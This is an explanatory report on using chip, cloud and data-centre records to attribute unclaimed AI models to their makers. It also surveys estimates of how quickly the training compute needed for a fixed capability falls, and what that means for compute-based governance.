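# Falling training compute and the use of compute records to attribute AI models

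## Compute records and how they can point to a model's maker

Compute records are the documents and observations that show which chips, how much electricity and which cloud services an organisation used to train or run AI models. They include sales ledgers, export licences, billing logs and satellite photographs of data centres. Researchers mostly gather them to measure the industry, and governments to enforce export controls. The records can also help with attribution, which means establishing which developer or state made a given model. If investigators found a dangerous model that nobody claimed, for example during the clean-up after a cyberattack or on a download site, they could use the records to ask who had the machines to train it.

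Harmless unclaimed models already appear from time to time. According to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, a Reuters report of March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on 11 March on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers query dozens of models through one interface. Many people guessed that it came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The chatbot gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot had given. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed, and in the version that LexisNexis carried he pointed to differences in how the model handled tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. A week after the model appeared, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said it was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The guesses had rested on the model's behaviour and advertised size.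 Xiaomi's announcement settled the matter, but a maker with something to hide would not make one.

### The vocabulary of training

A model consists mainly of its weights, often billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. A training run is one continuous computation of this kind. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training starts from the resulting weights and uses chosen examples, ratings and practice problems to shape how the model behaves and reasons.

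Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and further train them. This complicates attribution, because someone who adds only post-training to another developer's open weights has made a new model while doing only a small part of the computation behind it.

Compute can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The amount matters for attribution, and it is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Pistillo and colleagues compare this amount to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, the car's speed. Large training runs use 10^25 FLOP or more.

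### Who holds the records

Chip sales are the best-documented part of the compute record because few companies can make the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Chip designers and distributors keep sales records, and governments hold customs data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests using customs data to track key components. Outsiders can also reconstruct a good deal from company accounts and analysts' estimates. The fullest public attempt is *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025.

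The gaps are large in absolute terms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report from Epoch's data that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips trace to an owning company. (These are probably H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a fleet's speed, rather than physical chips, because the total matches Epoch's count in that unit.) They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million with no known owner. That would be more than the 615,000 Epoch estimates for the whole fleet of SpaceXAI, one of the five leading American developers. Epoch's count also leaves out smuggled chips. It cites an estimate that over 100,000 reached China in 2024.

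There may also be a licence file for chips that cross a controlled border. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licence applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain sales to China. One condition in the Federal Register that bears on attribution requires the final recipient to screen its own customers, so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

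That condition exists because the owner of a chip is often not the one who trains on it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. For a renter, the link between chip and trainer sits in the cloud provider's files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has a list of what providers already collect for commercial reasons:

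- the type and configuration of the hardware
- chip-hours consumed
- how the chips connect to one another
- power draw and network traffic

Identity checks on customers can also record the beneficial owner, the key people and the stated purpose. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide for criminal investigators to the traces that AI systems leave, adds rental contracts and payments. Usage patterns can also distinguish AI training from other work. Classifiers have done this with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in cooperative settings. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no systematic test has covered customers who disguise their workload.

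Governments have had little access to these files. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That changed in November 2026. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a speed measure from export law, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on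 who owns its customers. So records of rented capacity are starting to build up, but only among suppliers of covered chips, and mainly to catch customers from the listed countries.

Buildings and electricity use are harder to hide than contracts. Utilities know how much power a site draws, local authorities hold its permits, and anyone can buy satellite images. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Its analysts count the fans to work out how much heat the equipment can remove, then use that to estimate the power of the computers inside and the likely number of chips. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six separate estimates fell between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. By 3 December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI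 computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Its information on tenants is much weaker, because who uses a site, and how much of it, is often secret.

Developers' own disclosures fill some of that gap. OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has published its capacity over time in gigawatts, with about 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Governments can also demand disclosure. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The weakness of these disclosures is that developers write them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a remedy under discussion, in which developers would notify an authority before training a highly capable model and the cloud provider would confirm the notice before providing the machines.

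### From a capability to a list of names

Suppose investigators hold an unclaimed model that can break into well-defended networks. They test the model and estimate the least training compute anyone could have used to reach its level of ability. The estimate is possible because, according to Pistillo and colleagues, performance rises with training compute, with occasional surprising leaps. The actual maker may have used far more than this minimum.

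The floor then becomes a number of chips, by simple division:

chips = training compute ÷ (speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit format that Epoch assumes for frontier training. The table below shows what a 90-day run would require if it achieved a third of that speed, an assumption for illustration. The power column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s.

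| Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 200 | 0.2 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 2,000 | 2 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 20,000 | 20 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 200,000 | 200 MW |

A maker can use half as many chips by training for twice as long, but the time is limited. Training must continue past the date of the latest training data and finish before the model appears. If Hunter Alpha's stated data cutoff is correct, Xiaomi had about ten months, from May 2025 to March 2026.

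The candidate makers are everyone who owned or rented at least the estimated minimum number of chips during the period when the model was trained. By Epoch's median estimates, each of the five leading American developers had access to more than 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that a million could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. No plausible minimum would rule out a company with that much capacity, so capacity records can only eliminate smaller developers.

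Investigators need other kinds of evidence to choose among the remaining candidates. Some developers make a model memorise an odd piece of data as a mark of origin, and Staeves and colleagues list such marks alongside saved intermediate versions of the weights and the base model that the final one was adapted from. Style may also help. One commentator on Hunter Alpha argued that reasoning style is hard to disguise because it reflects how a model was trained. The idea is reasonable, but it seems to have led him to the wrong company. Informants matter as well, and Koopmanschap and Barten include whistleblowers among the main ways of finding hidden sites.

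### Four uses of the same records

Discussions of compute monitoring often run together several tasks that need different things from the records.

- Finding an unknown run means noticing large-scale training before, or without, any model to examine. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together.
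- Naming a maker means reducing the candidates to one. Compute records will rarely manage this without help.
- Ruling a maker out means showing that a suspect could not have had the chips. This asks for complete records, since a rented cluster abroad or a smuggled shipment destroys the alibi.
- Testing a maker's own account begins with a claim, for instance that a company trained its model on so many chips for so many weeks. Investigators compare the claim with purchases, power use and logs. Scher and Thiergart describe a strict form, compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, perhaps by rerunning some of the work, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

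Finding, naming and ruling out all depend on the minimum compute being so high that few organizations have it. A run that needs 20,000 chips stands out and has few possible owners. If 200 chips are enough, the run looks like the ordinary business of many firms, and hardly anyone can show that they lacked the means. Testing an account depends on this much less, because the investigators already know whose chips to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that, for arms-control-style agreements, monitoring chips in known facilities stays workable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, while searching for hidden ones becomes intractable. They estimate that detectability drops sharply at around 10,000 H100-equivalents for sites that nobody is trying to conceal. By the arithmetic above, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would already fall below that level.

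The main objection to attribution by compute is that the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Better algorithms and data reduce it every year, and distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can reduce it further. Faster chips also let the same calculation run in smaller buildings. Investigators can still convert a model's training compute into a number of chips, but that number becomes so small that a list of who owns that many chips no longer narrows down the possible makers. Pistillo and colleagues name algorithmic innovation as a weakness of any rule based on training compute, and Scher and Thiergart count it among the core difficulties of verification.

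Defenders of compute records reply that the newest models still need very large training runs. Developers tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models, so the minimum compute needed to surpass all other models stays high. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the training compute of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, has doubled about every six months over the past decade, though it cites data from 2022 and 2023. More recent evidence covers total computing power, not individual training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. However, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments and other work besides the final training runs.

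Even if the reply is right about frontier models, it covers only those models. A model that can break into networks can still do harm after newer models surpass it, unless defences have improved. The compute needed to reproduce that ability also keeps falling.

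## Models of how cheaper training widens the circle of possible makers

Compute records help identify a model's maker only while few organisations could have trained it. How long that lasts depends on how fast the compute needed to train such a model falls and how far smaller developers are behind the first one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out a simple early model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It concerns the spread of dangerous capabilities but applies to attribution with little change.

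### The access effect and the performance effect

The model starts from money. A developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns the dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the operations into performance, meaning a measured score such as accuracy on a test:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy, and in 2021 it cost $5.

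Every such improvement has two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance.

They illustrate the two effects with three imaginary actors: a large investor trying to build the best models in the world, a company with a moderate budget and no such ambition, and an individual or small academic group. Any model above a certain level of performance has "Capability X". At the start nobody can afford to reach that level. The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has reached a higher level. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a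 shorter account of the same work by Heim and Pilz, adds an even more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor already has when the company gets X.

Now suppose that an unclaimed model with Capability X turns up. If it was trained after the first round, records of who had enough compute narrow the candidates to one developer. After the second round they narrow them to two, and after the third they exclude nobody. The real list probably grows faster, because there are many more small developers than large ones. Investigators therefore need to know when the model was trained as well as what it can do. Only a handful of companies could have trained a model with given test scores in one year, but dozens might have been able to three years later.

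### How long the list stays short

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves without numbers. One extra assumption supplies them, namely that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by the same factor, g, every year. If the first maker used an amount C, a developer starting t years later needs C ÷ g^t. A developer with only C ÷ k can therefore match the first maker once g^t has grown to equal k, which happens after

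t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g) years

The table gives the wait in years for developers of different sizes. Published estimates of g run from about 3 to 60.

| Developer's compute, relative to the first maker's | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1/100 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1/20,000 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold drop in size adds the same delay, about two years at g = 3 and about half a year at g = 60, so being very small causes less delay than one might expect. The last row compares a single H100 with the roughly 20,000 that a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. This comparison is rough because it assumes that g stays constant while compute falls by more than four orders of magnitude, and that a tiny run gets the same proportional savings as a huge one. It also ignores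 whether the model would fit in one chip's memory.

Cheaper hardware shortens the wait for anyone whose limit is money. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year and that algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Together, a fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. In the formula, k becomes a ratio of budgets and the two rates add up in the denominator:

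t = ln(k) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(h))

where h is the yearly hardware gain. With h = 1.4, a developer with a hundredth of the first maker's budget waits 3.2 years instead of 4.2 at g = 3, and 1.7 instead of 2.0 at g = 10. At g = 60 the difference is about a month. The figure of 1.4 rests on price data from 2022 and earlier, so it may be out of date, but the faster algorithms improve, the less this matters.

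The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reached nearly the same result in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), which projected that the cost of training to any given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. This is weak confirmation, because both calculations assume almost the same rate of algorithmic progress, with efficiency doubling every eight or nine months.

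Export controls are meant to keep the hardware gains from some developers. CNAS estimated that by 2027 a developer confined to older chips that comply with the controls could pay roughly ten times as much for training, if the controls were as effective as possible. Even so, it expected such developers to stay only two to three years behind the frontier. The lag formula gives a similar result, since algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year offset a tenfold penalty in 2.2 years. An investigator could use export controls to rule out some companies as the maker of a model with a new capability, but probably not if the capability is three years old.

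All of this inherits three simplifying assumptions from Pilz and colleagues, which they relax later in the paper.

The first is that every actor's spending stays constant. If the smaller developer in the example doubles its compute every year, a hundredfold gap at g = 3 closes in 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

These models also assume that everyone gets the efficiency gains at the same time, but leading developers keep many of the methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and said almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that such methods now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and people changing jobs. Outsiders could therefore wait much longer than the table suggests. Investigators can't be sure which methods a hidden maker knew, so a cautious estimate of the minimum compute has to assume the best ones,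 which lengthens the list of possible makers.

The third assumption is that actors have only the models they train themselves. Someone who downloads open weights, or steals closed ones, gets the capability without a training run. Investigators might then use compute records to identify the maker but not the person who used the model to do harm.

### Barnett on eroding thresholds

The same arithmetic worries people who want governments to be able to stop dangerous training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would take that option away. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He starts from a proposed international agreement under which states ban training above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let one another check that they comply.

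The threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. Runs in monitored data centres that used to exceed the threshold now fit under it, so governments have to lower it. Lowering it does nothing about small, unmonitored clusters, where the same runs will fit before long. In the extreme case Barnett considers, someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics card, and he expects compute-based governance to be infeasible by then. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of the timing, although a consumer card is slower than an H100 and would reach that point later.

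Barnett lists fifteen ways of losing control and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model "Almost Impossible" to reverse, and losing track of existing chips only "Difficult". These ratings are his judgement, not measurements. The one for algorithmic progress is easy to accept, though, because a government can look for missing chips but can't make people forget a published training method.

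One possible response is to try to slow the discovery of methods that make training cheaper. Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on research that raises general AI capabilities, perhaps enforced by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. He sees some hope in how few people can currently push the frontier forward. The scheme would fail if those people moved to a country that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems took over the research.

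He also notes where one problem makes another worse. The combination of untracked chips and better algorithms matters a good deal for attribution. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, about a million chips have no known owner. At 20,000 chips a run, they would be enough for 50 large runs at once. After a hundredfold fall in the compute required, they would be enough for 5,000.

Other writers find the erosion less alarming. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes efficiency gains as "an incremental progression of techniques rather than an active circumvention", and regulators can plan for a gradual decline. But they would have to decide what the threshold is for, because one number cannot both single out the leading models and keep covering a particular dangerous capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. *Hardware-Level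 Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10^26 because frontier training has grown so much, which makes sense if the aim is to single out the leading models. To keep covering one dangerous capability, regulators would instead have to lower the threshold tenfold every two years or so at g = 3.

A halt at the frontier would not stop the list from growing either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If only the leader pauses, diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up. So g is large for smaller developers partly because the leaders keep working. Gan also considers a pause by both countries in which chips keep accumulating.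 A follower that broke the agreement after two years would need only 5.7 months to reach the frozen frontier, although the gap in capability had not changed. The numbers are illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but the direction of the results doesn't depend on them much.

### Whether the leaders' gains rescue the method

The reply that the newest models still need very large training runs rests on the performance effect, which lets leading developers get more from their budgets. Those budgets have also grown. Pilz and colleagues cite a training cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4. CNAS expected an oligopoly at the frontier and rapid proliferation behind it.

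None of this shortens the list for a fixed capability, because k in the lag formula compares the smaller developer with the first maker at the time of the first run. If the leader buys ten times as many chips next year, its advantage at the frontier widens, but the smaller developer still reaches Capability X on the same date.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, draws the same line in policy terms in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, where she separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". Tracking who is closest to human-level AI is a frontier target. Keeping people from getting a model that can help a novice hack the power grid is a fixed-capability target, and the cost of such a model drops quickly once someone has built the first one. She compares this to a world where the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until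 inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out mathematically when a lead lasts. They compare two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates, b for the leader and a for the follower. A measure of performance P is "meek" if the gap between them eventually vanishes:

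P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C) → 0 as t grows, for any b > a > 1

They call a measure "mighty" if some gap remains between the two developers. Any measure with an upper limit is "meek", because both developers eventually get close to the limit. In chess, the win rate against humans cannot exceed 100%, and a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. Playing strength against other chess programs may have no such limit, in which case the developer with the larger budget can keep its advantage.

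Some dangerous capabilities seem to have a ceiling, as the win rate against humans does. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little harm, and Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers on small budgets to reach that point eventually. Other kinds of harm have no obvious ceiling, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit or how quickly the attack adapts to the defenders, and there the leading developers' advantage matters. But the scale of an attack depends heavily on the compute used to run the model, and Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. A large attack may therefore be better evidence of who ran the model than of who made it.

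Defences could lengthen the wait before a smaller developer can make a dangerous model. If leading models find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, last year's dangerous capability stops being dangerous, and attackers need a better model every year. If defences multiply the compute an attacker needs by d each year, the wait becomes ln(k) ÷ ln(g ÷ d). For a developer with a hundredth of the first maker's compute (k = 100), g = 3 and d = 2 give a wait of 11 years instead of the 4.2 in the table. If d is as large as g, the smaller developer never catches up. Nobody seems to have measured d. It could be substantial in cybersecurity, if people install the repairs. The prospects for defence look worse in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

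Toner accepts that frontier models can sometimes help with defence, but treats this as one part of a larger effort during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Pilz and colleagues call it the critical period. For a developer with a hundredth of the first maker's compute, it lasts one to four years, as the table shows. During this time, governments can prepare hospitals, utilities and laboratories, and investigators can still expect compute records to give them a short list of possible makers.

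Some models may never have such a period. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. They think similar biological design tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons. One H100 running at a third of its top speed would perform 10^20 FLOP in under two days.

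## Statistical estimates of how fast training compute falls

Researchers infer g, the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, from lists of released models, each with an estimated training compute, some test scores and a release date. Their estimates range from about 3 to 60, partly because the data are thin and partly because the researchers measured different things, only some of which matter for attribution.

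### Two ways to measure it

The simpler method is to fit a line to the models that set records for low compute. A researcher picks a level of ability, finds the first model that reached it, and then keeps each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. These models should fall roughly along a line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against date, and the slope of the line gives g. For example, if a certain test score first took 10^25 FLOP, then 10^24 a year later and 10^23 a year after that, g is 10. The method needs almost no theory, but each line is fitted to only the few models that set records.

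The other method is to write an equation that links capability, compute and date, and fit it to many models at once, including those that set no record. A simple version is

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). This uses more of the data, but the answer is only as good as the equation. It is also very sensitive to k, which sits in the denominator of an exponent.

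### The estimates

Most later work starts from the figure that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured ability by loss, the error a model makes when it predicts the next token of a text. Their equation has two sources of error, one that shrinks as the number of weights N grows and one that shrinks as the amount of training data D grows:

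loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" assumes that better methods make each weight and each training token more effective, at a constant yearly rate. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, so the two rates add up to a rate for compute. After tests of about 90 versions of the equation, the estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to 3. A recalculation on updated data, reported by Epoch AI, widened the interval for the yearly factor to between 1.5 and 64.

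This figure is now mostly out of date. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they miss the gains from post-training, including those in the reasoning models that began to appear in late 2024. Policy documents still use estimates from about the same period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, cites a 2024 study for a two- to sixfold gain a year.

Models reach nearly full marks on most benchmarks, the standard tests of what they can do, within a year or two. To deal with this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The paper estimates k by comparing large and small models within three of Meta's Llama families, since members of a family share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among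 leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold a year. But each family had only four models. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold and the Llama 3.1 family twentyfold, and the intervals for the three together run from 1 to 50.

Other methods applied to the same data give different estimates. Fitting lines through the record-holders at ten levels of capability gives estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. A plain regression on compute and date gives 20. Estimating k from every model with a known compute, instead of from the three families, gives 2.7 or 3.5, depending on whether one tracks the most capable models or the most efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues expect these last two figures to be too low, because methods improved while compute grew and the fit does not separate the two effects.

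Aaron Scher prefers the line method. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he combined Epoch's compute estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a line for every five points on the index. The median line falls 16-fold a year. A weighted mean falls about 60-fold, which means that compute halves every two months. Scher chose the weights himself, to favour levels where many models had set records. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and seven and a half months later Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with about a tenth of that, a rate of roughly 47-fold a year. Weighing his results against earlier work, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

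Newer work explains much of the gap between 3 and 60. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Shared improvements in method cut the compute needed by an average model by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 a year. (In the fitted values, all of this gain falls between the first and second of the study's three periods and none between the second and third, so the yearly figure is shaky.) The compute used by the smallest model to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the two and a half years of data, that is about fivefold and 36-fold a year. So the average and the smallest model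 can give very different values of g, even in one dataset.

Two other recent estimates are close to the old figure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate a factor of about 3.5 a year from the growing length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.2 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), based on how fast the price of reaching a fixed score with open-weight models falls after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The price of running a model is only indirect evidence of the compute needed to train one.

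A 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 paper, covers most of this literature. Its best guess, which includes post-training, is that training compute falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The reviewer calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it unlikely that so many different approaches would all point to rapid progress by coincidence.

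| Estimate | Data | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3; later 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, equation | 3 Llama families, leading models to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, lines | 10 capability levels | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
| Scher, lines | models of 2023–2025 | 16 (median), 60 (weighted mean) | 2–30,000 across levels |
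| Mertens and colleagues, average model | 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | none given |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | lengths of software tasks | 3.5 | 2–40 in Epoch's table |
| Scher, forecast | his lines and earlier work | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | review of the literature | 10 | 2–50 |

### Catching up and leading

Scher distinguishes two things that people call algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an earlier model has already reached, and anyone can observe it by comparing released models. Frontier progress is the increase in the best models' capability that comes from better methods. Measuring it would require knowing, for example, how much compute the methods of 2023 would have needed to match the best model of 2025, and nobody has used 2023 methods to train a model that capable.

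There are good reasons to expect catch-up progress to be faster. Once a model exists, others can train on its outputs. Rivals also learn that the capability is possible, and often which approach produced it, so they waste less effort on dead ends. The first developer may also have used more compute than it needed. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in Scher's data to pass 45 points on the index. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, a difference too large to come from one week of improvement in training methods.

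The results of Mertens and colleagues support the same conclusion. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of leading models to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the top model of their first period and that of their last. Better methods contributed much more to the performance of small models. Still, catch-up progress need not always be faster than progress at the frontier. Scher points out that if extra compute improves frontier models less and less, better methods could be equivalent to an enormous amount of compute there.

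Attribution usually depends on the catch-up figure. An investigator with an unclaimed model typically knows that some public model could do the same things a year or two earlier, and wants to know the least compute a competent latecomer would have needed. A latecomer can use every advantage of coming late, including other models' outputs, so Scher keeps distilled models in his sample. Ho, Denain and colleagues leave them out of their main estimate because they are studying how capability depends on the compute of a model's own training run, a reasonable but different aim. The frontier figure matters only if the unclaimed model can do something that no known model could do when it appeared. In that case the maker had no other model to copy, and the investigator can assume a much larger run.

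### What is wrong with the numbers

The line method relies on too few data points. Scher's line at 45 points on the index falls 30,000-fold a year, while his line at 50 points, which passes through two models released about five weeks apart, falls only twofold. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training compute would fall 5^12-fold, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

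Bad compute figures make this worse. Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it from whatever information they can find, and some important models, such as OpenAI's o1, are missing from the data. The line method also selects for errors, because underestimating a model's compute makes the model look like a record-holder. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates like 200-fold a year until he found mistakes in the database entries for a couple of small models. Mertens and colleagues relied on one website's estimates for 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, but their main results held up when they removed those models.

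Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests, which would make later models trained with less compute look better than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on benchmarks that leading laboratories report with scores on benchmarks they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With k at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in compute, which would matter for a line covering six months but hardly for one covering three years. The test is weak, though, because a laboratory can tune a model for a benchmark it never reports.

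Post-training distorts the estimates in both directions. Studies limited to pre-training miss some savings. The Epoch AI review cites work suggesting that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the compute. But studies that count the better scores and leave out the compute spent on post-training overstate the savings. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth of the pre-training compute for the vast majority of his models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. Reasoning models also move some of the work from training to use. In his Qwen comparison, the base models were about equally capable before post-training, and the newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens to get through the same tests.

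Distillation causes a similar accounting problem, because the usual figures count the student's training but not the teacher's. Excluding distilled models from the sample doesn't solve this, since laboratories often don't say which models they distilled. That may be why Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate moved only from 6 to 5 when they put the known distilled models back in.

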